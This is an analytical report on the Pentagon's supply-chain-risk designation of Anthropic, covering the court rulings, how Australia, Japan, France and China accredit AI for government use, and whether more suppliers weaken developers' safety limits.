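The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Each has its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The table compares the parts of the statutes that mattered most.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
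| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the information on them |
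| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main notice at issue | To Congress, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To the supplier beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Route to court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress passed both laws out of concern about tampering. A typical case would be a foreign spy service hiding malicious code in a router that the Pentagon later buys. Both definitions easily cover that case, but they differ over a supplier that openly builds its product to do less than the customer wants. It is hard to call such a supplier "an adversary", but it is certainly "any person", and it could "manipulate" a product without subverting it.

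### The California ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, not at a company's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements showed that it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no explanation of why a company that had argued its case openly, and offered to help with its own replacement, would sabotage its models.

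The government had also changed its account of the risk. On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

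The Pentagon also skipped several required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth then sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss the less intrusive measures he was supposed to have considered.

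Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment right to a fair procedure. The government had publicly labelled the company a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work before giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought that with earlier notice, Anthropic could have corrected the belief that it could access models the Pentagon was already running.

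Her third main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied on the timing of the measures, Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and complaints in the designation documents about its statements to the press. She saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before doing the paperwork, except to make an example of the company.

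Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, mainly because the company had not developed the argument. Anthropic also lost one of its claims against several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because Lin found that they had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, the three judges who would later decide the section 4713 case refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation until they ruled. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The designation stayed in place, so contractors still could not use Claude on defence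 contracts, MeriTalk reported.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words of the definition their ordinary dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade association for technology companies, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model's design to deny one of its functions.

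The developer's reasons do not matter under this definition. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found ample evidence of a risk. The restrictions built into Claude had already blocked some government work, and the dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

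Katsas was also much more willing than Lin to accept how the Pentagon had reached its decision. He wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected its request for reconsideration on 3 June. But Hegseth had already announced on 27 February that his decision was final, which made the later chance to change his mind worth less.

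Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Courts often read lists this way. For example, a rule against burning, slashing or otherwise altering the furniture probably does not forbid moving a cushion. Henderson concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

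The text gives each side some support. In the 2018 law, Congress used "any person", although it had used "an adversary" in an existing statute, and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Both choices favour Katsas. But his definition of "manipulate" covers so much ordinary product design that the more sinister words in the list seem almost unnecessary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law pointed to narrower threats.

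The rulings are compatible as interpretations of the two statutes. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but they did not bind his court on section 4713. Anthropic's victory therefore did little for it at the Pentagon, where one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out.

### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal?

The courts disagreed more directly about the First Amendment. Katsas agreed that it protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still received a large Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons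 in January 2026, and acted only once Anthropic had refused the contract term. The judges had taken much the same view in April, calling the refusal "the impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Lin also relied on timing but reached the opposite conclusion, because the Pentagon had worked within Anthropic's limits for two years and spoke of a security risk only after the dispute became public. The timing cannot settle the matter, because Amodei refused the term in a public statement on 26 February, so the refusal and the speech were the same act.

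The two courts also applied different tests. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, found that it was, and required the government to show that it would have acted the same way anyway. The government weakened its position by telling her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. That inference seems too strong, since Hegseth had offered on 24 February to drop the threat if Anthropic agreed, and the government's lawyers made their argument months later.

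Henderson did not decide the First Amendment question because she had found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. For now, a developer in Anthropic's position can safely campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it may face exclusion if it refuses to supply its model for such weapons.

### Safety limits as grounds for exclusion

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a developer's safety limits can themselves be a supply chain risk. This could apply to nearly every leading model, because developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. Even a refusal to help design a biological weapon fits the definition, because it "denies" a function. Agencies are unlikely to exclude a model over that refusal, but only because officials agree with it.

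Limits written only into a contract fit the definition less well. Anthropic's usage policy could not stop Claude from answering, so it did not by itself deny the Pentagon any function. Katsas used the dispute over the overseas operation to connect the contract to the model. A developer that insists on a contractual limit may therefore give officials reason to suspect it will train the same limit into its next model. Henderson objected that, under this reasoning, any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

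The ruling could also make it riskier for a supplier to keep effective safeguards than weak ones. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, can deny a function far more directly than the monitor on Claude Gov could. The Pentagon has agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, so it has no reason to object now. Henderson warned that if the Pentagon changed its mind, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

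An agency still has to find that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. An agriculture department would struggle to show this if it excluded a chatbot for refusing to write rude letters. The Pentagon can meet the test more easily, since the D.C. Circuit gives extra deference to judgements about national security and did not require Hegseth to study narrower options in detail, such as keeping Claude for summarising reports but excluding it from weapons systems.

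The decision therefore strengthens the government's position in future negotiations. The government can now lawfully impose part of the penalty that changed the developer's choice in the bargaining example, without a boycott and without showing that the developer meant harm.

### The government's defence and the industry's objection

The government's basic position is that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute made this argument in the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. The court's docket lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The imbalance shows how widely the designation alarmed people outside the government, but is not evidence about what the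 statute means.

A more practical defence is that the Pentagon could not solve its problem just by ending its own purchases, because contractors also sold the military products that contained Claude. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned this concern and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. However, the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The government had a real gap to close, but the Pentagon could probably have closed much of it by banning Claude in the contracts where it mattered.

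Technology companies object that the ruling turns a law against espionage into a way to force contract terms on suppliers. CCIA warns that the decision treats transparent licensing terms as a security threat and will make commercial firms less certain about working with the military. The association has an interest in the outcome and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its worry about uncertainty is reasonable, because a company can't easily predict which of its terms a future defence secretary will find unacceptable.

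There is little sign so far that the leading AI companies are leaving the government market. Eight suppliers signed the May agreements two months after the designation. They may have felt safe because they had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which would mean that the threat of exclusion was working. A smaller firm with plenty of commercial customers might decide never to bid, and its absence would be much harder to notice.

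### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

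The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few requests for full-court review, but they are more likely to grant one after a split decision on a new and important question.

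The notice argument may have a better chance than it first appears. On 18 August, the D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must share its unclassified evidence with a company and let it respond before applying such a label, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin found no principled difference between that label and Anthropic's designation under section 3252. But the court sent the Hesai decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label, so winning on notice alone might not get Claude readmitted.

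Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's old position. The Pentagon had already moved most of its classified work to other models, and it could still choose not to buy Claude. Contractors would benefit more, because they could use Claude in military work again unless their contracts prohibited it. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, while the judges in Washington considered their case. That part of the dispute may therefore continue as well.

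### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government could plausibly have used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had also threatened to invoke, to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov on the existing terms or deliver it ahead of a commercial order.

Using the Act to remove Anthropic's limits would have been much harder. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, and that a version of Claude trained without safety restrictions was a product it had never sold. The government might have answered that a limit on use is not a term of sale, and that deleting a contract clause does not create a new product. That answer is more convincing for the usage policy than for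 retraining.

No court decided these questions, because the government never issued the order. The threat still mattered in Lin's case, because she saw it as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. An official who believed that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its next model would have had little reason to force the company to build one, although a customer can need a product and still distrust its maker.

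## How do other countries approve AI for government use?

In the US, prices, politics and contract terms all changed while developers were seeking approval, so it is hard to isolate the effect of accreditation. Other governments use many of the same models under different approval rules. Australia and Japan mainly check whether a cloud service protects data, much as FedRAMP does. France also asks whether a foreign government could force the cloud company to hand data over. China tests a model's answers, including those about politics.

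### Security assessment in Australia

Australian agencies rely on the Information Security Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An independent assessor, certified by the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, checks a service against the government's Information Security Manual. According to IT Brief Australia, an assessment can cover information classified as OFFICIAL, PROTECTED, SECRET or TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL is for routine government work, while PROTECTED is for information whose release could damage the national interest. Salesforce's *IRAP PROTECTED-level collaboration platforms*, a vendor's guide, describes IRAP as an assessment, not a pass-or-fail test. Each agency reads the assessor's report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, as a US official does when signing an ATO.

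At the PROTECTED level, other companies' models can reach government through cloud hosts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that an assessment completed in August 2024 had added seven services, including Bedrock, bringing its total at that level to 158. AWS put the total at 167 by June 2026. Amazon could add Bedrock to a long list of services that assessors already knew. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud carries OpenAI's models, has also published new assessments (Anderson, 2026, *2026 Independent IRAP Assessments of Microsoft’s Azure, Dynamics365 and Microsoft 365*).

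AWS's announcements give the date the assessor finished but not the date the work began, so they don't show how long Bedrock's assessment took. An assessment of Bedrock does not mean every Bedrock model is available to Australian agencies. AWS's *Information Security Registered Assessors Program* limits the assessment to services in its Sydney and Melbourne regions, so it would not cover a model that Amazon ran only in the US.

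The Department of Home Affairs assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products as suitable for information at the OFFICIAL level, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. This central assessment spared each agency from repeating the work. As in the United States, models offered through hosts could be used with more sensitive data than the developers' own services could.

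Australia also runs GovAI, a shared service through which agencies can obtain AI models. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google, Nvidia and Writer. This range makes lock-in to one developer less likely, but agencies could not learn from a security assessment which model to prefer. Google's models on the service are from the Gemma family, in which Rickman found a bias against women. GovAI may offer newer versions without that bias, but an agency would have to test them to find out.

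The United Kingdom also leaves much of the judgement to the buyer. Departments can assess a cloud service against 14 security principles published by the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Security and content checks in Japan

Japan registers cloud services in advance through the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), which dates from a government decision of January 2020, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese AI company. A cloud provider declares which controls its service meets, an outside auditor checks the declaration, and a government committee decides whether to register the service. In principle, ministries must choose a registered service if it will handle confidential information.

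Japan's ISMAP does not require a separate registration for each AI model. If a cloud company registers the platform on which it runs other developers' models, it does not have to list those models, and the developers do not have to register them. This rule is in a footnote to *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), the Digital Agency's binding guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI.

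New models can therefore arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025. That same month, a presentation by Japan's Digital Agency (2025) listed it as available through Amazon on the Government Cloud, a set of approved clouds that ministries share. By November, according to Japan's Digital Agency (2026), staff could choose it in Gennai, the government's own AI workspace. That is at least as fast as the two months Biggs calculated for Claude 4 to reach a US government cloud. So fast entry through hosts also happens outside FedRAMP, and seems to follow from approving the platform instead of the model.

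The cloud host still affects which version of a model a ministry gets. In the same presentation, the example from Microsoft's cloud was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, even though GPT-5 was already out. A ministry that had built its systems on Microsoft's cloud may have had to wait longer for a current model than one that used Amazon's.

OpenAI has also tried to supply the Japanese government directly. In October 2025 it announced that the Digital Agency would give government employees a version of Gennai that ran on OpenAI's technology (OpenAI, 2025). The Japan Times reported that OpenAI planned to obtain ISMAP certification and that other agencies would get the jointly developed services once the services were secure enough. Nearly ten months later, the table of enterprise products in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed three audit standards but not ISMAP. OpenAI may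 record national registrations elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence that it was still waiting for certification. ISMAP alone also cannot explain why Gennai's chat tool offered Claude and Nova but no OpenAI model in November 2025, because ministries could already use OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

The procurement guideline, which took effect on 1 September 2026, adds checks that ISMAP leaves out. It warns ministries that a model may produce politically biased text, or text that harms the national interest because the model poorly reflects Japanese language, culture and history. It also warns that relying on a single family of models can raise costs and entrench bias, which is very close to the lock-in argument about values.

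*Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts 33 requirements in the guideline's procurement checklist. Ministries should normally impose 20 of them, including identifying the exact version of the model and designing the system so that the ministry can change supplier. Offering several models to choose from, or answers suited to Japanese culture, only earns a bidder extra credit.

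For systems that the public will use, bidders must also limit harmful bias and unfair discrimination. Japan's Digital Agency suggests using several models, since each may have its own ideology, and asking whether any law restricts what a model may say on particular subjects. Its examples of evidence include the AI rules of the developer's home country. The requirement to limit bias does not automatically apply to a tool that only officials use, such as one that summarises care notes, but the staff who run it must still monitor it for bias. When the developer releases a major update, those staff must check the new version's answers before users get it.

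These checks could affect the values of the AI models that Japanese ministries use, but they are part of purchasing and testing, not ISMAP. They also do not apply to systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, so they would not cover most uses like those in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Foreign legal control in France

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its technical and legal requirements. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, operators of qualified services must not be subject to other countries' extraterritorial laws. The main concern is American law, such as the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can order an American company to produce data that it controls, even if the data are on a server in Paris. France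 therefore treats an American company's legal obligations as a security risk, which the company cannot remove with better encryption or more guards.

On 5 February 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu repeated the requirement to use SecNumCloud services for particularly sensitive data, including health data, according to the law firm Delsol Avocats. A French health agency that wanted a chatbot to summarise patients' files could not use Claude on a cloud that Amazon itself operates, because Amazon is subject to American law, but could use a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, on a qualified French cloud. The rule does not mention Mistral, but it excludes the clouds through which Mistral's largest competitors usually supply their models.

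American technology can still qualify if an American company does not operate it. On 17 December 2025 ANSSI qualified S3NS, a cloud service from the French defence company Thales that uses Google's technology (ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025)). Thales says in *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* that it controls the operations and the data, and that Google has given it access to the source code. The decision covers infrastructure and platform services, so it does not necessarily extend to Google's Gemini models.

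A developer could follow the same route by letting a French company run its model, but it would have to give that company a copy of the model's weights, which are usually the developer's most valuable secret. Developers that already publish their weights would lose much less. SecNumCloud therefore probably favours developers, French or foreign, that are willing to give up control over their models. In principle, a French operator could offer a Chinese model with public weights.

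France's armed forces ministry gave Mistral a three-year framework agreement, with formal notice on 16 December 2025, Army Recognition reports. According to DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*, the forces will run the models on France's own infrastructure, and Mistral will fine-tune them (train them further) on defence data. The stated purpose is to suit the models to military work, but further training could also change what they refuse to do.

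The defence agreement is good evidence that France prefers a domestic developer, but not that SecNumCloud caused that preference. SecNumCloud qualifies commercial cloud services, whereas the armed forces are using their own computers. Civilian ministries had also arranged to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026, according to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Ministers who want to reduce France's dependence on American companies have reason both to write strict cloud rules and to buy from Mistral, so the rules and the purchases would probably occur together even if neither caused the other.

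American officials apply a similar test by examining foreign ownership before they grant a facility clearance. The test attracts less notice in the United States because most leading developers are American and can pass it.

### The unfinished European scheme

The European Union has been trying since 2020 to create one cloud certification scheme, the EUCS, for all its members. Some governments wanted it to include protection from foreign laws, according to EUISS, the EU's security research institute. National schemes should normally disappear once the European one takes effect, as Agence Europe reports in *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*. A purely technical EUCS, which American cloud companies could pass, could therefore replace France's SecNumCloud.

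On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would limit certification to technical risks. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the aim is to exclude sovereignty requirements as far as possible. The Commission says the new act and a planned law on cloud and AI development would deal with sovereignty separately, after which work on the EUCS can resume. A final draft of the scheme was still pending in February, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

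The separation might not help American hosts much. If the planned law kept foreign-controlled clouds out of sensitive government work, American hosts could pass certification and still be barred from that work. But the separation would make clear that politicians had excluded them for reasons of sovereignty, not because assessors had found a technical weakness.

### Content tests in China

China requires developers to register AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, supports that registration. It adds practical detail to the 2023 regulations on generative AI, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explained when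 the requirements were still a draft.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "the socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or undermining national unity. It also includes terrorism and pornography. The second is discrimination, including by ethnicity, sex and age. The other three concern commercial violations, individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Assessors test a model with three sets of questions.

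| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The question bank for the first test must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks in the socialist-values group, or 400 in all. The third test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300 questions. Risky answers still count against the model in the first test, so together the tests favour models that discuss Chinese politics in ways the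 authorities accept.

The standard also affects a model's values through rules on its training data. A developer must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors later check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

These numbers are less strict than they look. A model can pass the first test with up to 100 risky answers in a sample of 1,000. The 90% mark is a requirement in the main text, but the refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods. The Georgetown University researchers who published the standard's English translation doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Some of the companies the standard governs also helped to draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

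The tests could also miss a bias like Gemma's, even though sex discrimination is on the list. A reviewer who reads answers one at a time, without comparing those about men with those about women, would probably see nothing wrong.

The standard covers services for the public, so a ministry's internal assistant might fall outside it. But if the assistant used a model that its developer also sold to the public, it would share much of the public version's training, and so would any copy a foreign government adopted. Japan's suggestion that buyers ask about legal limits on a model's answers is therefore sensible. Its 2025 warning about DeepSeek concerned a different risk, that foreign authorities might censor or seize data on servers in their country.

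### What each system selects for

| System | What officials approve | Who finds approval easier | How it affects model values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRAP | A cloud service's security | Hosts with many assessed services | Indirectly, by limiting which models are available |
| ISMAP | A cloud platform's security | Hosts that register a whole AI platform | Indirectly, though a separate guideline tells buyers to check for bias |
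| SecNumCloud | A cloud's security and its freedom from foreign law | French operators, and developers that let them run their models | Indirectly, by favouring some developers |
| China's registration | A public AI service, including its answers | Developers that train their models to pass | Directly |

Hosts appear to matter because of accreditation itself, since they also matter in Australia and Japan, which have neither the Pentagon's politics nor the $1 deals. American models are popular in both countries, but this is weaker evidence of accreditation's influence, because officials might choose those models for their quality under any security rules. IRAP and ISMAP do not require vendors to allow any lawful use, the demand that led to Anthropic losing its place at the Pentagon.

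A country without a leading AI developer can negotiate the terms on which it gets access to foreign models. Japan's Government Cloud operates under contracts governed by Japanese law, and ministries can use foreign models there without sending data abroad. France obtained access to Google's source code, as well as an operator that Google does not control. These terms give a government more control over its data but do not change how a model answers.

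Governments have less power over training. Japan's guideline tells ministries to seek information about a model's training data within reasonable limits. But a note in its contract checklist, quoted by Hamamoto, says suppliers may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy because accuracy depends so much on the underlying model. The note recommends that ministries ask for technical help with improvements instead. Retraining a main model for one ministry would rarely make financial sense, though a developer may help write better standing instructions.

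A foreign government's access to a model can also depend on the developer and the US government. In June 2026 Japan's digital minister said that the government had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the news aggregator Pulse Augur. The access came through Project Glasswing. That same month, a US export control order led Anthropic to suspend its top models. It is unclear whether the order affected Japan, but a contract under Japanese law could not have obliged Anthropic to break it.

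Japan is trying to improve its position by supporting domestic models. More than 180,000 officials can use Gennai, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which makes the government a valuable customer. It has chosen five Japanese developers for trials. The Digital Agency said in its announcement of the results, *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), that it wanted models that suit the Japanese language and respect the country's culture and values. It plans to start paying for the best ones in the financial year beginning in April 2027.

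In August 2026 the agency was preparing to compare three of the Japanese models with Claude and Nova, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). A domestic model could be useful in negotiations even if it did not perform best. If it were good enough for most office work, Japan would have the kind of alternative that lowered the price in the example of Nash's solution. If it were much worse, officials would probably keep using Claude, and Anthropic would know that they had little choice.

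## Would faster approval and more suppliers protect safety limits or weaken them?

In February 2026 the Pentagon had one frontier model on its classified networks, and the model's developer was refusing the Pentagon's terms. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, and newer entrants reported that approval took less than three months. A government with that many suppliers no longer depends on one developer's values, but it can also replace a developer that keeps a limit. More choice therefore threatens limits that only one company insists on much more than it threatens limits that nearly all developers share. It could also help a government tolerate one company's refusal, because another company's model can do the work.

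### The Pentagon's case for many models

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues for using several models, mainly on grounds of quality. Vincent writes that Michael told reporters in September that the leading developer changes every month, or maybe every week. President Trump had already made buying from several developers official policy. On 5 June he gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the best models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorization act.

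Having several suppliers also protects against breakdowns. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, Eyre notes that customers who use several cloud providers usually do so for security, because a public service may stop if its only cloud provider fails. Competing suppliers should also charge less.

Officials are more likely to notice a model's values when they have more than one model. In Rickman's study, Gemma's output played down women's care needs and Llama 3's did not, so a council that ran the same notes through both might have spotted the difference.

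### The case against easy replacement

The argument that faster approval and more suppliers weaken safety limits starts from gaps in the law. A use can be lawful and still dangerous, as Anthropic argued about combining purchased data into profiles of Americans. Until Congress acts, a developer's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such a use, but it does little to prevent the use if the government has a substitute ready. In the earlier bargaining example, the government accepted a limit when a substitute took 18 months to approve and rejected it when approval took three months.

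Competition also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A developer that gives up a contract to keep a limit loses the revenue, and its rivals see how much money they could lose by doing the same. Within an agency that has several models, if one model refuses an official's request, the official can try another, so the least restrictive model may determine what the agency can do.

Faster approval leaves less time to find out how a model behaves. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted this trade-off in his January strategy memorandum, where he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Imperfect alignment means a model does not reliably do what people intend.

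These are good reasons to worry about easy replacement, but dependence still isn't a good safeguard, because slow approval protects the values of whichever developer was approved first. If the only model on the classified networks had come from a developer with few limits, the same delays would have kept a more cautious rival out.

### When a limit survives competition

Suppose one developer's model would be worth 100 units a month to a government, but a safety limit reduces that to 96. A rival developer permits every use. The government chooses the rival's model if it is worth 97, but keeps the first model and accepts the limit if the rival's is worth only 95. If the models are equally good apart from the limit, the government always chooses the rival's. The limit stays in place only if the rival's model is worse by more than the value lost to the limit, if every developer refuses the use,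 or if the law forbids it whoever supplies the model.

The number of suppliers matters because a government needs only one developer willing to allow a use that the others refuse. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use whatever the consequences, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 80% with one supplier, 41% with four and 17% with eight. For a use that each would refuse 99% of the time, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the chance with eight suppliers is still 92%. Real developers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that adding suppliers weakens contested limits much more than widely shared ones.

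A government can also use several models at once. It could give most of its work to the first model and send the rest to the permissive one. The limit would then hardly restrict the government, and the first developer could keep both the limit and the contract.

Whether a developer would be satisfied if the government used another company's model instead depends on why the developer has the limit. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it could meet that concern by keeping Claude out of them. But it objected to mass surveillance partly because of what surveillance would do to Americans, who would be no better off if the government used another company's model to monitor them.

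The Pentagon now has more suppliers to choose from, but so far this has not led it to tolerate Anthropic's limits. In September, when it had agreements with eight other suppliers, Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. One reason may be that keeping track of different terms for each model takes work.

### Could developers refuse together?

If every leading developer refused the same use, the government would have no permissive supplier. But an agreement among developers to refuse could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has applied that rule to groups that defended their agreements as serving the public.

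In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. who represented poor defendants had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would improve the defence their clients received, but the court found the boycott illegal. AI developers who jointly refused to supply models for surveillance could reply that they were not asking for money and stood to lose contracts. They would find it harder to answer *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, saying that insurers would use them to make poor decisions about treatment. The court ruled against the dentists because they had jointly withheld something their customers wanted. The developers' refusal looks similar, although a court might give more weight to the safety reasons.

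Developers can reduce their antitrust risk by each deciding alone to refuse a use, even if they expect the others to do the same. The risk grows if one chief executive tells another that he will hold out only if she does. Developers may also jointly ask Congress to ban the use, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The suit shows that public statements alone can lead to a lawsuit, but it may not settle whether developers could jointly refuse military work, because it is not about terms of use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but officials would be unlikely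 to grant one that let developers jointly refuse the government's terms.

Even a lawful joint refusal would be hard to organise. Eight companies have already accepted lawful use, and the first company to abandon a joint refusal could win the others' business. Each would also risk exclusion, a penalty that the D.C. Circuit upheld against Anthropic. The Pentagon could hardly exclude every leading developer at once, but it could start by excluding one. A joint refusal would also give the Pentagon much stronger grounds to complain about private control than Anthropic's refusal did, because the military would have no alternative supplier.

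### Contract terms that make leaving easier

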